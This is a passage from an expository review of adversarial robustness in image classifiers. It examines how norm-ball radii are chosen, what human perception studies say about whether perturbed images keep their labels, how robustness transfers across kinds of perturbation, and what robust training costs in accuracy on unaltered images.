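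This finding counts against treating L1 or L2 as the natural choice, but it doesn't establish a replacement. "Best" here means the best balance between two properties that Eilers and colleagues chose, and no person judged the pictures. They also weight the two properties equally, and someone who cared more about smoothness would choose a larger p. They tested no p above 2, so the study doesn't tell us about L-infinity. Because they scale each measure to its lowest and highest values in the tested range, a wider range could change the best p. If they are right that the best p varies by task, a benchmark would have to either use a slightly wrong p for every model or use a different p for each, which would make the models impossible to compare.

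### The race-distance defence

A defender of 8/255 can argue that a shared radius makes results comparable, even if no theory shows that it is the correct one. Sprinters' times are comparable because they all run 100 metres, though no theory makes that the correct length for a sprint. Shirian and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that testing within a fixed norm ball allows reproducible comparisons across attacks and models.

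On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 46% in 2017 to about 75% on the 2026 leaderboard, and readers can see that progress only because the radius stayed the same. L1 has no equally settled convention. Shirian and colleagues use a main radius of 4 on CIFAR-10, while *Adversarial Frontiers* uses 12, so readers can't compare their scores without rerunning the tests at the same radius.

The choice of radius is not entirely arbitrary, though. Comparing models at an L-infinity radius of 0.5 would give no meaningful ranking, and at 0.3 on MNIST a model can do well with a shortcut that takes one line of code. Benchmark designers therefore need some evidence about the dataset before they set a radius. The usual radius on CIFAR-10 passes the existing checks. It is well below the distance at which perturbed images from different classes could coincide, and under L-infinity it ranks models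 in nearly the same order as the full curve of accuracy against radius.

Risse and colleagues found that networks trained at a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST lost accuracy at a different rate beyond roughly that radius. They suggest that this could be a sign of overfitting, in which training moves the boundary between classes just past the tested radius and no further. A good result at one radius therefore may not carry over to larger ones. Researchers could make this easier to see by reporting accuracy at several radii and norms, and by stating the norm and radius each time, as in "74% at L-infinity 8/255" instead of "robust".

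Unlike a race distance, which only determines who gets a medal, a training radius also affects which mistakes the model makes, and those mistakes matter when someone wants to use the model.

Eilers and colleagues fixed the loss of accuracy and let the radius vary, because they thought the usual ways of picking a radius made comparisons difficult. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* had suggested the same idea in 2019 as a more direct way to set a training radius. A tester comparing two models this way would report how large a change each one withstands before its accuracy falls to a stated level. The tester would then have to justify that level instead of a radius, for example by explaining why a model counts as failing when its accuracy falls to a third of its usual value, when a hospital might set the limit at a loss of 1%.

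## Whether people see the norm ball as the same image with the same label

The usual radii make sense only if people still see the same image after an attacker has changed it by that much. "The same" can mean that nobody notices the change or that people would still give the image its original label, and either can hold without the other. Someone looking at a photograph of a dog through a grey haze notices the haze and still says "dog". If someone has neatly changed the 3 on a 30 speed-limit sign into an 8, a passing driver notices nothing odd and reads 80.

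Robust accuracy depends on the label, so a model that calls a hazy picture of a dog a cat is wrong whether or not anyone sees the haze. Whether people notice the change matters when an attacker has to get a picture past an inspector. If people can't tell two pictures apart even when comparing them, they will give both the same label, so a radius at which nobody notices a change also preserves the label. That radius may be much smaller than necessary, because people can recognise a dog through plenty of visible haze.

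### A shifted digit and an extra stroke

Suppose a picture of 28 by 28 pixels shows the digit 1 as a white line on a black background, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the line one pixel to the right turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white, but people would still read the result as a 1. Adding a horizontal stroke of eight white pixels at the top left of the line changes far fewer pixels, yet it turns the 1 into a 7.

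| Norm | Moving the 1 by one pixel | Turning the 1 into a 7 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 40 | 8 |
| L1 | 40 | 8 |
| L2 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 1 |

Under L0, L1 and L2 the harmless shift is the larger change, and under L-infinity the two are equal. So under all four norms, a tester who chooses a ball small enough to exclude the 7 also excludes the shifted 1. Two pictures can look alike without being close in any of these norms.

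The same is true of photographs. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two CIFAR-10 pictures that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. A network classified the altered dog as a cat and the altered horse as a truck. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each picture had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, over 30 times the usual L2 radius, and the largest single change was at least 0.87, nearly 28 times the usual L-infinity radius.

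*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) gives further examples, using colour and texture. It reports how often people preferred an altered picture, with 0.5 meaning that they chose it half the time. For a standard pixel attack, the score fell from 0.497 to 0.332 when the researchers let its average L-infinity size grow to about 0.34, more than ten times 8/255. The paper's own attacks, which recolour or retexture a picture, reach similar sizes, but their scores fell only from 0.476 to 0.437 and from 0.433 to 0.406, and neither drop was statistically significant. Preference is an imperfect measure here, since someone may notice that a photograph has new colours and like it anyway.

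An attacker can also use a person's judgment of similarity instead of a norm. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, built a program that generates altered pictures, hides those the network still reads correctly, and asks a person to pick the remaining ones that look closest to the original. The program bases its next batch on those picks. On a digit network trained to withstand L-infinity changes of 0.1, a one-step attack at that radius succeeded on 10% of the digits, while the person-guided search succeeded on 73.3%. The comparison favors the new method, because the one-step attack is weak and the person-guided search had no radius limit. But Salamati and colleagues counted only pictures that people could still read correctly, so the network was making many errors that the norm-bounded test could not find.

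Borji says one reason for the mismatch is that a norm treats all pixels alike, whereas people rely more on some, such as those that form edges or lie in parts of a picture that attract attention. The next experiment tested this directly.

### The smallest change that people notice

The just-noticeable difference is psychologists' term for the smallest change an observer reports seeing. Sen and colleagues used it to test the idea behind norm balls, that some pixel norm matches human perception. If one does, every picture has a radius below which people notice nothing and above which they notice a change, whatever form the change takes. The radius may vary from picture to picture, and the experimenter doesn't have to know it in advance.

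Sixty-eight workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, viewed three pictures that often appear in papers on adversarial examples: a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each press of the right arrow key made a hidden change one step stronger, and each press of the left arrow key undid one step. Participants submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. Of the ten kinds of change for each picture, eight were simple patterns that moved a chosen set of values towards the middle of the brightness range, and two came from standard attacks.

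Four further trials checked that people were paying attention by making the picture suddenly very noisy at step 20. Sen and colleagues excluded anyone who submitted a picture before step 18 or after step 22 in any of these trials, which left 42 people.

The decisive comparison uses two patterns that change the same number of values. If a pattern moves s values by a steps each, its size under the p-norm is a times s to the power 1/p. Two patterns with the same s and a therefore have the same size for every p, so if a pixel norm matched what people notice, they would notice both patterns at the same a. On the cat image, one pattern changed the red value of 288 scattered pixels and the other did the same to 288 pixels around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered dots at 62 steps and the change around the eyes at 37. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once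 in 100,000 experiments, so no pixel norm fits what people notice.

Colour also affected when people noticed a change. On the panda image, they noticed a change to the red value of 288 scattered pixels at a median of 57.5 steps. The median was 31 steps when the same number of values changed on only 96 pixels, with red, green and blue changing together.

In one case, people found a larger change harder to see. They noticed a change to a 101 by 101 pixel square in the middle of the panda at a median of 6 steps, but noticed a change to the whole picture, including that square, only at 9.5. At the same strength, the change to the whole picture is at least as large as the change to the square under every norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black and white animal.

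Some norms still fit perception better than others. The table uses two rectangles in the middle of the cat, one of 96 pixels and one of 10,201. People noticed the smaller one at a median change of 35 brightness steps and the larger one at 12. The table gives the size of each just-noticeable change under several norms, in brightness steps. A norm that matched perception would give both changes the same size.

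| Norm | Small rectangle | Large rectangle | Larger size divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
| L2 | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| L3 | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| L-infinity | 35 | 12 | 2.9 |

L1 gives too much weight to the number of changed pixels, and L-infinity doesn't account for it. Across all of Sen and colleagues' pictures and patterns, the 3-norm varied least, though still considerably, and it did better than the three other kinds of distance they tried.

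The human data suggest a value above 2, but Eilers and colleagues found best values of 1.3 to 1.5 without human observers. Sparsity and smoothness may therefore be poor proxies for what people notice.

The median participant noticed the one-step attack on the panda when its total size was 1,068,581 brightness steps, or about four steps for each of the picture's 268,203 values. That is 4/255, the usual L-infinity radius on ImageNet, so about half of the participants had noticed the attack by the time it reached that radius. The result covers only one picture, and the participants were looking for a change, but it gives little support for calling that radius imperceptible. The same total is about 120 times the L1 size of the just-noticeable change to 96 scattered pixels, so an L1 radius small enough to keep the scattered changes invisible would rule out nearly all of the one-step attack.

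### Whose eyes set the threshold

A median threshold means that half the observers noticed the change earlier. The median might be enough for getting a picture past one random passer-by, but getting it past a team of inspectors requires knowing the threshold of the most observant one. Sen and colleagues show the spread between participants in box plots and base their main comparisons on medians. Some of that spread was unrelated to eyesight. In the attention checks, the change came at exactly step 20, but participants' submissions were scattered around that number, probably because a held key repeats.

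Excluding inattentive people also affects the standard. Sen and colleagues discarded 26 participants, 38% of those they had recruited. That is sensible in an experiment on what people can see, but a radius meant to describe what a bored security guard will notice should perhaps be set with people like them included.

The participants used their own desktops, laptops or tablets, so screen size and brightness varied. They could also flip back to the original picture at any time. Sen and colleagues point out that a real inspector may never have seen the original, and would then probably need a larger change before becoming suspicious. The election experts mentioned earlier, who looked at physical examples, accepted 16/255 as imperceptible, four times the size at which the median participant noticed the one-step attack on the panda. The two groups looked at different things in different conditions,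 so neither is wrong, but a tester who calls a radius "imperceptible" has to say for whom and in what setting.

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Elsayed and colleagues found that attacked images led people to make mistakes when shown briefly, but generally not when people had enough time to choose. Borji adds that the effect was small and the changes were large enough to see.

Salamati and colleagues measured agreement between observers more directly. For each of ten pictures, they showed 20 students and researchers, aged 22 to 36, the original with up to 20 altered versions and asked each person to choose the five closest to it. On average, a participant's five choices differed from the group's average by 0.73 of a choice, while the five that L1 ranked closest differed from it by 1.18. They conclude that perception is consistent across people and that L1 does not match it.

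Both conclusions depend on how many altered versions each participant saw, because the researchers had removed those that no longer fooled the network. If all 20 remained, people choosing at random would differ from the average by 3.75 choices, so 0.73 would be strong agreement. If only six remained, random choice would give 0.83, so 0.73 would be little evidence of agreement. L1 also differs from the group by less than half a choice more than a typical participant does, which is weaker evidence against L1 than Sen and colleagues provide.

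None of these studies set out to compare groups of people. Sharif and colleagues recruited only in the United States, although their participants were between 18 and 78 years old, and the participants in the Salamati study were young and worked or studied at a university. There are reasons to expect groups to differ. People with red-green colour blindness might need stronger changes to notice a pattern that affects only the red values. Many Germans write a 1 with a long upstroke that an American may take for a 7, so panels in Berlin and Boston could disagree about whether an extra stroke had changed a digit. These studies don't show how large such differences are or whether they would change a radius much.

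### The same distance with different labels

Sharif and colleagues asked people to label pictures instead of judging how similar two pictures were, because pictures can be similar in many ways. Separate groups saw different versions of the same pictures, and each person chose from ten labels. If the groups chose different labels, the versions could not be equivalent to a human eye.

One group saw unaltered pictures. Another saw pictures altered to fool a network while keeping as much of their original appearance as possible. A third saw pictures altered by a similar amount, but in a way intended to mislead people as well as the network. For the handwritten digits, a team member made the misleading pictures in a photo editor while watching the network's answers. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the team used the same kind of automated attack for both groups. It steered the second group's pictures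 towards a high score on structural similarity, a measure of how well the patterns in two pictures match, and the third group's towards a low score.

| Pictures and norm | Size of the change | Unaltered | Attacked, kept similar | Attacked, made misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L0 | 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Photographs, L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Photographs, L-infinity | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

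The figures give the average share of labels that matched the original. At an L2 distance of exactly 6, people did almost as well as on unaltered photographs when the attack preserved the image's structure, and much worse when it did not. A tester who knew only the distance couldn't predict which would happen.

People's confidence in their answers averaged 4.19 on a scale of 1 to 5 for the misleading digits, so they were sure they were looking at another digit. It fell to about 3 for the misleading photographs, which suggests that many people were guessing because they could not make out a clear object. The digits are therefore good evidence that a small change can produce a new label, while the photographs mostly show that a change can destroy the old one.

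The distances for the photographs are large. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 because they found no published upper limit for an imperceptible L2 change, and they accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. Their study shows that a seemingly small norm does not guarantee a similar picture, but it does not show that the ball people actually use on CIFAR-10 is too large.

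Sharif and colleagues report 299 participants in the abstract published in the conference proceedings, but the group sizes in their full paper (201 for the digits and 99 for each of the other two studies) add up to 399. The discrepancy doesn't affect the pattern, since the largest differences are far too big to depend on 100 people.

### Errors that the standard test counts as successes

If a model reads the 1 with its extra stroke as a 1, the standard test counts the answer as correct because the tester has kept the original label. Tramèr and colleagues call a picture an invariance example when people give it a new label but the model keeps the old one. They call the familiar kind of adversarial example, in which the label stays the same but the model's answer changes, a sensitivity example. Attacks such as AutoAttack search only for sensitivity examples.

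Researchers made invariance examples from 100 random MNIST digits. For each digit, a program tried small rotations and shifts to find the nearest training digit of a different class, then used that digit to guide the change. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the norm limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. All 40 agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain disagreements about the altered ones.

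| Limit on the change | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, median of 25 pixels | 55% | – |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The table shows how often at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label. The success rate of handmade attacks rose from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten when the radius grew from 0.3 to 0.4. The brightness of the strokes probably explains much of this. At 0.3, an attacker can dim the old stroke to 0.7 and draw a new one at 0.3, which is less than half as bright. At 0.4, the attacker can dim the old stroke to 0.6 and draw the new one at 0.4, which is two-thirds as bright, so the new stroke looks much more like part of the digit.

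These rates are minimums in one sense, since a failed attempt doesn't prove that no relabelled picture exists inside the ball. But the samples are small. The 26% is 13 digits out of 50, and the true share for this method could plausibly be from 16% to 40%. Even if it were 16%, a model that scored 100% on the standard MNIST test, which uses a radius of 0.3, would be wrong by these judges' standard somewhere in the ball around at least 16% of digits.

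Tramèr and colleagues then compared several models with the people, on only the pictures that people had given a new label. An undefended network gave the new label to 33% of these pictures at 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. A network trained at 0.3 with Mądry and colleagues' method gave it to none at 0.3 and 16% at 0.4. Another defence, which had reported 60% robust accuracy at 0.4, agreed with people on 8% of the pictures at that bound. The samples are again small, with 21 pictures at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. The undefended network agreed with people more often because it changes its answer more readily and sometimes happened to change it to the right one, not because it understood digits better.

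A model whose developers had certified by proof an accuracy of 87% at 0.4 did no better. On the 100 pictures from the program, it kept the original label for 96% and agreed with the people on 63% (the figure in the paper's introduction is 60%). On the 50 handmade pictures, it agreed with the people on 12%.

The proof was correct and the model behaved as it guaranteed, but people gave new labels to 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of the handmade ones. The model agreed with people on 63% and 12% of the pictures, respectively, which are exactly the shares whose labels people left unchanged. A model that always gave the original label would score about the same.

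A model that ignores large changes can still do well on ordinary test digits because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the dataset contains hardly any of the in-between shapes that the model would get wrong. MNIST also contains cues that people don't use. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST, though not in the world at large, and small changes to each pixel can't alter that number much. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on slightly rotated and shifted digits brought models closer to the human labels, but models trained that way for large radii still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

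MNIST is especially open to this criticism because its usual radius is so large. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist large changes. For photographs, they give examples but no human study. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19 and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22, while random noise of the same size was invisible. They also cite work in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and a change of 32/255 moved CIFAR-10 images from one class towards another. All of these changes exceed the usual radii.

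### Attacked photographs at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the usual CIFAR-10 radius. Their best model withstood AutoAttack on 7,371 of the 10,000 test images. They asked three people and GPT-4 to label the attacked versions of the other 2,629 and rate their confidence. The three people then labelled the original versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals.

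Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid pictures, roughly 280, most raters made the same mistake as the model. For instance, an attack had added what looked like bird or deer features to a picture of something else. In the rest, raters could not make out a clear object.

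The raters labelled only the 2,629 hard pictures. If they would have labelled all the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, which implies that they were right on about 64% of the hard pictures. If they had made mistakes on 5% of the other pictures, the overall figure would be about 87%.

The raters were members of the research team. They knew CIFAR-10 well, which probably helped them guess, and they had a stake in the finding that attacks can spoil pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues describe the study as small and published an online quiz so that others could add their own labels. Because the raters were three people and one language model, a single rater's habits can determine whether a picture counts as valid.

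Another reason for caution about the 90% figure is that AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool the network, not people. Bartoldson and colleagues say that the human figures don't show how people would perform if someone attacked them directly. A search of the same balls for images that mislead people would probably find more of them, so 7% is not an upper limit on how often the label can change within 8/255.

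The share of invalid pictures also depends on the model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacked pictures mislead people more easily when the network under attack is itself robust. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed with changes that mean nothing to a person, but an attack on a robust network has to alter features that people also use, such as edges and textures. As models become more robust, more of their remaining errors may be on pictures that people misread too.

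The best model on the July 2026 leaderboard has a robust accuracy of about 75% at this radius, which is 25 points below 100% and 15 points below the human estimate. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid pictures from the test, which raises their own model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

Their forecast of how robust accuracy grows with larger models and more training data also levels off at about 90%, and they take the match as a sign that invalid pictures explain the limit. The match is suggestive, but the forecast extrapolates far beyond any existing model, and the human estimate could fall by several points under a slightly different assumption.

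The evidence counts less against 8/255 on CIFAR-10 than against 0.3 on MNIST. Most CIFAR-10 images keep their label under a strong attack, and those that don't more often become unclear than take on a new label. Training at this radius therefore pushes the model to ignore some changes that matter, but only for a small part of the test set.

### What makes a label right

A defender of the original labels can argue that a photograph of a horse is still a photograph of a horse, even if an attacker has made it look like a dog. On this view, people who see a dog are mistaken, and a model that answers "horse" is correct. The argument has some force when the label records a fact about the world and the picture is only evidence of it. Suppose a biopsy has confirmed a tumour, and someone alters the scan so that no radiologist can see it. A model that still detects the tumour from faint traces is right,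 but it would be scored as wrong if radiologists voted on the label.

Borji similarly argues that experts or accurate physical measurements, not the average person, should determine the correct label. That standard would change the three studies, because Sharif and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues asked people what they saw, and Bartoldson and colleagues asked raters to guess.

The objection fails when the altered picture could just as well have come from the other class. If someone adds a stroke to a 1 and produces exactly the picture that another person would have drawn as a 7, no model can classify both correctly. A bank would like its machine to read the amount the customer wrote on a cheque, but the altered picture no longer contains that information. The machine can only report the amount now on the cheque or send the cheque to a clerk.

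The vote-counting rules also favour the original label when people are unsure. If half the judges say "horse" and half say "dog", Bartoldson and colleagues count the picture as a valid horse, because two of four raters were right. Tramèr and colleagues would also retain the original label, because no new label had reached 70%. A tester could instead keep a picture only if 70% of judges still gave the original label. That rule would exclude more pictures and support a smaller radius. It would suit a developer who worries more about training a model to ignore real differences than about leaving some harmless changes untested.

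## What robustness inside one ball gains and costs elsewhere

The inventors of the norm-ball test hoped that work on it would help with harder problems, but in 2018 Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign that it had. In later experiments, training inside one ball usually gave a model some resistance to other changes, though how much depended on the ball and the change. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, by far more for some classes than for others.

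### Training under one norm, testing under another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against L-infinity changes of 4/255, half the usual radius, and against L1 changes of about 7.84. The L1 attacker can move seven of a picture's 3,072 color values across their full range, while the L-infinity attacker can move all of them by up to 1.6% of that range. The table gives the share of 1,000 test pictures that each network classified correctly. In the last column, the attacker uses whichever of the two changes works.

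| Trained against | Unaltered | L-infinity | L1 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The worse of the two for each picture | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

L1 attacks fool that network on five pictures in six, so a buyer who took 71% to mean "robust" would be badly wrong about them. Robustness transferred much better in the other direction, as the network trained against L1 attacks withstood L-infinity attacks on 53% of the pictures without having been trained on them.

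Training on both attacks raised L1 accuracy by 46 points compared with L-infinity training alone, and lowered L-infinity accuracy by about five. So most of the first network's weakness came from the choice of training attack, which a developer can change. Some conflict between the two kinds of robustness remained, because a network that matched both specialists could have scored up to 66.2% in the last column. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests the scores might fall if the attacks restarted from more random points, although Tramèr and Boneh report 20 restarts on CIFAR-10.

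On MNIST the result was much worse. A network trained at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 kept 91.1% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of that size, but only 12.1% under an L1 attack of size 10 and 11.3% under an L2 attack of size 2. An undefended network scored 12.4% and 8.5% on the same L1 and L2 attacks. The trained network had learned to ignore pixel changes below 0.3, much like the rounding trick described earlier. L1 and L2 attackers can change a few pixels by more than that.

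The same thresholding hides the gradient. A black pixel has no effect on the network's answer until it passes 0.3, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to brighten. A gradient attack under L2 left the network with 78.1% accuracy, while an attack that uses no gradients left it with 14.0%. Training against all three norms at once gave at best 52.4% against an attacker free to pick any of them, because the network learned the same thresholds and the gradient attacks used in training couldn't get past them. Both the dataset's black and white pixels and the training method contributed to this failure.

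Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker rotate a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. When the attacker could choose between that and an L-infinity change, the L-infinity network's accuracy fell to 8.7%. A network trained on both kinds of change reached 65.7%, but dropped to 56.0% when the attacker could combine them, for instance by using half the limit for each on the same picture.

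### When the data force a choice

In some tasks, no training method can produce both kinds of robustness. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial task, and a version with concrete numbers shows why. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak feature is 0.03 times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 300 times the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

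An L-infinity attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move each weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03. The sum of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time, so a robust classifier must rely on the strong feature and accept 95% accuracy. An L1 attacker with a total allowance of 2 can flip the strong feature but can move the sum of the weak features, which averages 300 in size, by only 2. A classifier that resists this attacker must therefore rely on the weak features.

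No classifier can resist both the L-infinity and the L1 attack. After the L-infinity attack, an input labelled +1 has a strong feature that is usually +1 and weak features that tend towards −1. After the L1 attack, an input labelled −1 has exactly the same features. Any answer is right for one input and wrong for the other, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks can't add up to more than 100%.

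Tramèr and Boneh warn that such distributions are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that the conflict is inevitable in practice. Their CIFAR-10 result of 61.1%, against a ceiling of 66.2%, suggests that the conflict is mild for photographs at these radii.

### Changes that nobody trained for

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested 48 adversarially trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their main score covers six attacks that developers were not supposed to train on: L1 changes, elastic warping, altered JPEG compression, fog, snow, and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. For each attack, they added up a network's accuracy at six strengths and divided the total by the best that training against that attack achieved. A score of 100 means a network does as well as one trained against that attack.

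| L-infinity training radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against L-infinity | Score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training at 1/255 more than doubled the score against attacks the network had never seen and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by half a point. This is about the best evidence for the original hope that training against one kind of attack would help against others. At larger radii, the L-infinity score and the score against other attacks diverge. A tester who looked only at the L-infinity column would choose the network trained at 16/255, which does worse against the other attacks than the one trained at 4/255 and misclassifies more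 unaltered pictures.

Training against L2 changes worked better still. The best L2 network scored 50.7 against the six attacks, with 76.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures. L2 training has a small advantage in this test because one of the six attacks uses the closely related L1 norm, but it also helped against warping, snow and Gabor noise, though not fog. Training on L-infinity and L2 together took twice the computation and raised the best score only to 50.9.

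Some of the gain is available without any attacks in training. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised an ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 while its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose slightly, from 94.2% to 95.1%. (These networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, so their accuracy isn't comparable with the table.)

A 2023 revision of the same paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, tests models on the full ImageNet with eight attacks at a fixed strength and scores them by plain accuracy. A human study checked that the images kept their meaning at that strength.

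| Network | Unaltered | L-infinity, 4/255 | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained at L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained at L2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, undefended | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained at L-infinity 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, trained at L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |

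In the older ResNet-50 design, L-infinity training improved accuracy against every one of the eight attacks, though for Gabor noise only from 0.9% to 1.2%. But a large modern network with no defence, which fails on every picture under L-infinity, beat the defended ResNet-50 by nine points on the unforeseen attacks. DINOv2, another large network without adversarial training, did best of all at about 27%. These networks are bigger and saw more data, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is useless. It does show that a zero on the standard test can go with better results elsewhere. (The paper gives DINOv2's own L-infinity accuracy as 15.3% in one table and 27.7% in another.)

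Adversarial training has benefits even when nobody attacks the model, including easier reuse on new tasks, which RobustBench's maintainers mention. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* used an adversarially trained classifier to generate pictures by altering an image to raise the score of a chosen class. That works only if the features behind the score look like the class to a person. Raters also saw bird and deer features in the attacked pictures of Bartoldson and colleagues, which suggests the same about the features behind those scores.

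### Preparing for attacks that nobody has seen

Some researchers train for transfer directly. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), consider a developer who trains against one set of changes and then faces a larger set that contains it. They split a network into a part that turns a picture into features and a part that turns those features into an answer. Their central quantity, variation, is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of a picture, averaged over pictures.

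Dai and colleagues prove that moving to the larger set of changes raises the loss by at most the variation in the features over that set times two constants, which limit how sharply the model's final part and the loss can respond to a change. If the constants multiply to 2 and the variation is 0.1, the loss rises by at most 0.2. The developer can't measure variation over changes that nobody has thought of, so they penalise variation over the changes used in training instead. This helps only if small variation on the smaller set implies small variation on the larger one, which isn't always true. If the training set of changes contains only the unaltered picture, its variation is always zero, however much the features change when somebody alters the picture.

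In experiments, the penalty could improve robustness to unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet. Dai and colleagues got their best results by combining it with training under the perceptual metric LPIPS, where it improved accuracy against LPIPS attacks by 21%.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead proposes updating a deployed model when a new kind of attack appears. This suits a spam filter, whose operator sees new attacks every week and can tolerate a few failures before the update. It suits a model in a car less well, because the first failure may cause a crash.

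Recent methods that cover several norms at once still require a choice of radius for each norm. *S2O* (2026) claims the best published accuracy against an attacker who may use L1, L2 or L-infinity changes, at two sets of radii. The first set is 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 2/255 for L-infinity, and the second is 12, 1.5 and 8/255. The combined accuracy can't exceed the accuracy against the hardest of the three attacks, so whoever sets the radii also decides which norm limits the combined accuracy.

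*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (September 2026) reports that new training objectives improve only marginally on ordinary adversarial training when a model faces diverse attacks. Larger models and combinations of models help, but the paper describes them as too expensive to deploy.

### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

The artificial task with 10,000 weak features also explains why robust models misclassify more unaltered pictures than undefended ones do. An undefended classifier can use the weak features and be right 99.9% of the time, but a robust one has to ignore them and is right only 95% of the time. Whether robustness reduces accuracy on real pictures in the same way depends on how much of their information is in features that a small change can overwrite.

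On CIFAR-10, robust models now lose less accuracy on unaltered pictures than they used to. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a fairly small network, ResNet-18, with and without attacks at 8/255. Training with attacks raised its error on unaltered pictures from about 7% to 15.5%, and the resulting network classified 43.6% of attacked pictures correctly. Its accuracy was about 41 points lower on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, compared with about 18 points for the best model on the July 2026 leaderboard. That model is only two points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the undefended network that Tramèr and Boneh trained in 2019.

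Extra data probably explains part of the improvement, since Bartoldson and colleagues trained on millions of synthetic images. They also used larger networks and better image generators, so the leaderboard alone doesn't show how much each change contributed. It also understates the accuracy still lost to robust training, because an undefended network with the same size and data would probably beat the undefended one from 2019. More data won't close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy under attack would take about 10^30 calculations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

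The loss of ordinary accuracy is larger on ImageNet. In the comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, ResNet-50 lost 21.6 points when adversarially trained at 8/255. A newer ConvNeXt-base network trained at 4/255 matched the undefended ResNet-50 on ordinary images, but was still 11 points behind the larger undefended ConvNeXt.

The loss of ordinary accuracy depends largely on the training radius. In the 2019 experiments on 100 ImageNet classes, training at 1/255 lowered ordinary accuracy by half a point, and training at 32/255 lowered it by almost 16. A tester who wants a single figure can add ordinary and robust accuracy together, as recent papers do according to *S2O*. The sum ranks models as if half of all pictures came from attackers. A model with 90% ordinary and 50% robust accuracy therefore ties with one that scores 70% on both. If only 3% of the pictures come from attackers, the first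 model is right 88.8% of the time and the second 70%.

### Which classes bear the errors

Averages also hide large differences between classes. The table shows how often the ResNet-18 that Xu and colleagues trained misread four kinds of picture.

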